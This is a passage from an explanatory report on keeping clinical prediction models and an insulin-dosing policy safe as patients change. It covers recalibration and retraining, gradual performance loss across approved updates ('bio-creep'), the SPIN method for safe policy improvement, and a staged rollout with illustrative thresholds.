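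A model can also rank patients well but have a fault that recalibration would fix. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use over the next six years. Without updates, its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than in training. But its forecast of the beds needed each day was off by an average of 7.4 beds, compared with 4.0 when the researchers retrained it every six months. In a dosing policy, predictions that are wrong by a similar amount for everyone would produce wrong doses even if the model still ranked patients correctly by sensitivity.

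A hospital can start with the smallest correction and retrain only if that fails. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Developers updated the model only when monitoring showed a need, and over six years they retrained it once and recalibrated it twice. The original version came to overestimate the risk.

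### Retraining on old, new or mixed records

Old records may describe patients who no longer resemble the current ones, but new records are few. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared ways of updating a model using glucose-sensor data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted which weeks would include more than three long spells of very high glucose. They divided each of four datasets into six periods. After each period, they either left the model unchanged or retrained it on all past data, the latest period only, or a random sample of all past data.

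Training on all the data or on the mixed sample gave the best and steadiest predictions. Training on the latest period alone gave erratic results and widened the gaps between groups defined by sex, age, and caregivers' income and education. The mixed sample was about as large as one period's data, so the number of records does not explain the difference. The number of patients might, because each period had only about 17 to 30 on average, with many weeks of data from each, while the mixed sample drew on everyone seen so far. A hospital with thousands of new patients might lose much less by training only on recent data.

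A model retrained on all available records can be slow to reflect changes in care. If a ward has five years of records from before doctors adopted a new steroid and two months from after, the newer records make up about 3% of the total, and a model fitted to all of them will barely change. Williams and colleagues suspect that this happened in their simulation, where even the retrained models' bed forecasts got worse over the six years. Developers can give recent records more weight, but they should then test the resulting model on each group of patients.

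More frequent retraining doesn't clearly help. In the Australian simulation, quarterly retraining did no better than half-yearly. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found that weekly retraining reduced the average gap between predicted and actual risk from 5.2 to 3.1 percentage points, but that comparison is with no retraining.

An update that improves average performance can still leave some patients worse off. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, using data from 1.7 million operations on US veterans. They updated the models whenever overall calibration worsened. Depending on the period, the updates narrowed or widened the gaps in performance between Black and White patients, or between women and men. A hospital with subgroup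 limits therefore has to repeat every subgroup test after every update, including a simple recalibration.

### Learning from records the policy has shaped

Training a new policy on records made under the old one can also introduce errors. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show that when a risk score already affects treatment, its replacement can be miscalibrated. How much this matters depends on how often the software changes outcomes and how developers update it. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, found that models updated incrementally were more vulnerable to this problem than models refitted on all the data.

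In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) estimated how retraining affects the performance of CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They reviewed 100 consecutive alerts and judged that roughly one in ten patients avoided a bad outcome because of the alert. In simulations based on such figures, each retraining lowered the model's AUROC by less than 2 points (on a scale of 100), but the losses added up.

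Removing patients who triggered an alert and then did well discards the false alarms, although it seemed to reduce the bias because the alert might have saved those patients. For insulin, this would mean discarding every day on which the policy cut a dose and no low blood sugar followed. Many of those days would have been safe at the higher dose, so the remaining records would exaggerate the danger and could make the next version too cautious. It is safer to keep all the records, along with the logs of doses and rescue sugar, and to check the new version on any patients randomly assigned to usual care.

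### Small losses that add up

Approval tests can also let performance slip a little at a time. Suppose a policy keeps patients in range 76% of the time, and a hospital accepts any new version that is at most 2 points worse than the last. Five updates could each pass the test and together reduce time in range by 10 points, to 66%. If every version must instead be at most 2 points worse than the original, time in range cannot fall below 74%, apart from errors in the tests.

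Drug researchers call this gradual loss "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software with a margin of 5 points. In one simulation, the proposed versions slowly got worse. In another, they improved for a while, then alternately declined and improved. The table shows the share of true cases that the software detected at the end of each simulation.

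| A new version had to be acceptable compared with | Slow decline | Gains, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing each update with the original version prevents bio-creep but can lose later gains, because an update worse than its predecessor still passes if it beats the original. Comparing with every approved version did well in both simulations.

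It did badly when the relative performance of the versions kept changing. Some poor versions looked good during their tests, and the software detected 68.7% of cases on average, compared with 71.2% without updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this harder problem. Feng and colleagues also left out software that recommends treatment. For an insulin policy, both versions have to be compared on current patients, since the original's 76% came from a population that may no longer exist.

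A fixed safety limit stops harm from rising above 2%, but it would still allow lows to increase from 1% to 1.9% over several updates. The hospital therefore needs both the limit and the comparison with earlier versions.

### Improving a policy while patients keep changing

An average over past patients can favour the wrong version if its performance is falling. Suppose a candidate policy would have kept patients in range 80% of the time in the first of the past six months, falling by 2 points a month to 70% in the sixth. The current policy rose steadily from 70% to 75% over the same months. The candidate's average is higher, 75% against 72.5%, but if the trends continue, next month it will keep patients in range 68% of the time and the current policy 76%.

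Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, built a method called SPIN that compares forecasts instead of averages. It adds forecasting to the Seldonian safety test:

1. Estimate how each policy would have done in each past period by reweighting the records, as in off-policy evaluation.
2. Fit a curve to those estimates and extend it into the future.
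3. Measure the uncertainty by randomly flipping the signs of the curve's errors, refitting it, and repeating this hundreds of times.
4. Adopt the candidate only if the low end of its forecast is above the high end of the current policy's forecast.

They tested SPIN on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes whose insulin sensitivity and other characteristics varied between two settings. The policy set the same two numbers in the mealtime insulin formula as in the earlier Seldonian experiment, starting near their best values. When the person's characteristics stayed constant, SPIN and an older Seldonian method that ignores trends were both safe. When they changed, the older method often adopted policies worse than the starting one, while SPIN did so about 5% of the time, as intended. The average gains were similar.

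Slow drift was more dangerous for the older method than fast drift. In a companion test on product recommendations, the older method chose a worse policy 20% of the time under the slowest drift and 12% under the fastest, compared with 5% to 7% for SPIN. Fast drift makes results so variable that they rarely meet the older method's confidence requirement for an update.

SPIN assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the policy's own actions do not cause the drift. A hospital that adopts dexamethasone within a few weeks breaks the first assumption, and a policy that changes how staff care for patients may break the second. SPIN also needs some randomness in past doses. It guarantees only that a new version is no worse than the current policy, so if the current policy has already broken the 2% limit, the new version may break it too.

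### Releasing the update in stages

The new version should reach more patients at each stage only after it has met a condition set in advance. The thresholds here are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The software calculates doses that clinicians do not see | Two weeks without missing or malformed doses, and a pharmacist finds no dangerous dose among those that differ by more than 20% from the dose given |
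| Advice only | Clinicians on one ward see each dose and write their own order | No repeated error among the doses they reject, and at most 15 lows in 1,200 patient-days |
| Limited use | The new dose becomes the default for a random half of patients on a few wards, with clinicians free to change it | Lows within the overall and subgroup limits, and time in range within the agreed margin of every approved version |
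| Wider use | The hospital adds one ward at a time | Before each addition, the ward's patients resemble those tested, the alarms are running and staff have practised a shutdown |

A version passes if the ward sees 15 or fewer lows in 1,200 patient-days, which takes a month on the 40-patient ward. A version with a true rate of 2% would pass less than 5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1% would pass about 84% of the time. Clinicians may correct bad doses during this stage, so the hospital has to count lows again once the new dose is the default. Unless several hospitals pool their results, limited use will last much longer for patients with kidney impairment, because their separate limit takes far more data to test.

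A hospital can use the same stages to restart a suspended policy. If it only had to repair a simple data fault, a few days of silent running might be enough before the policy gives advice again. A retrained policy should go through all four stages. Staff need something to switch back to at every stage. After a breach, that should be the fallback, because the previous version is the one that failed.
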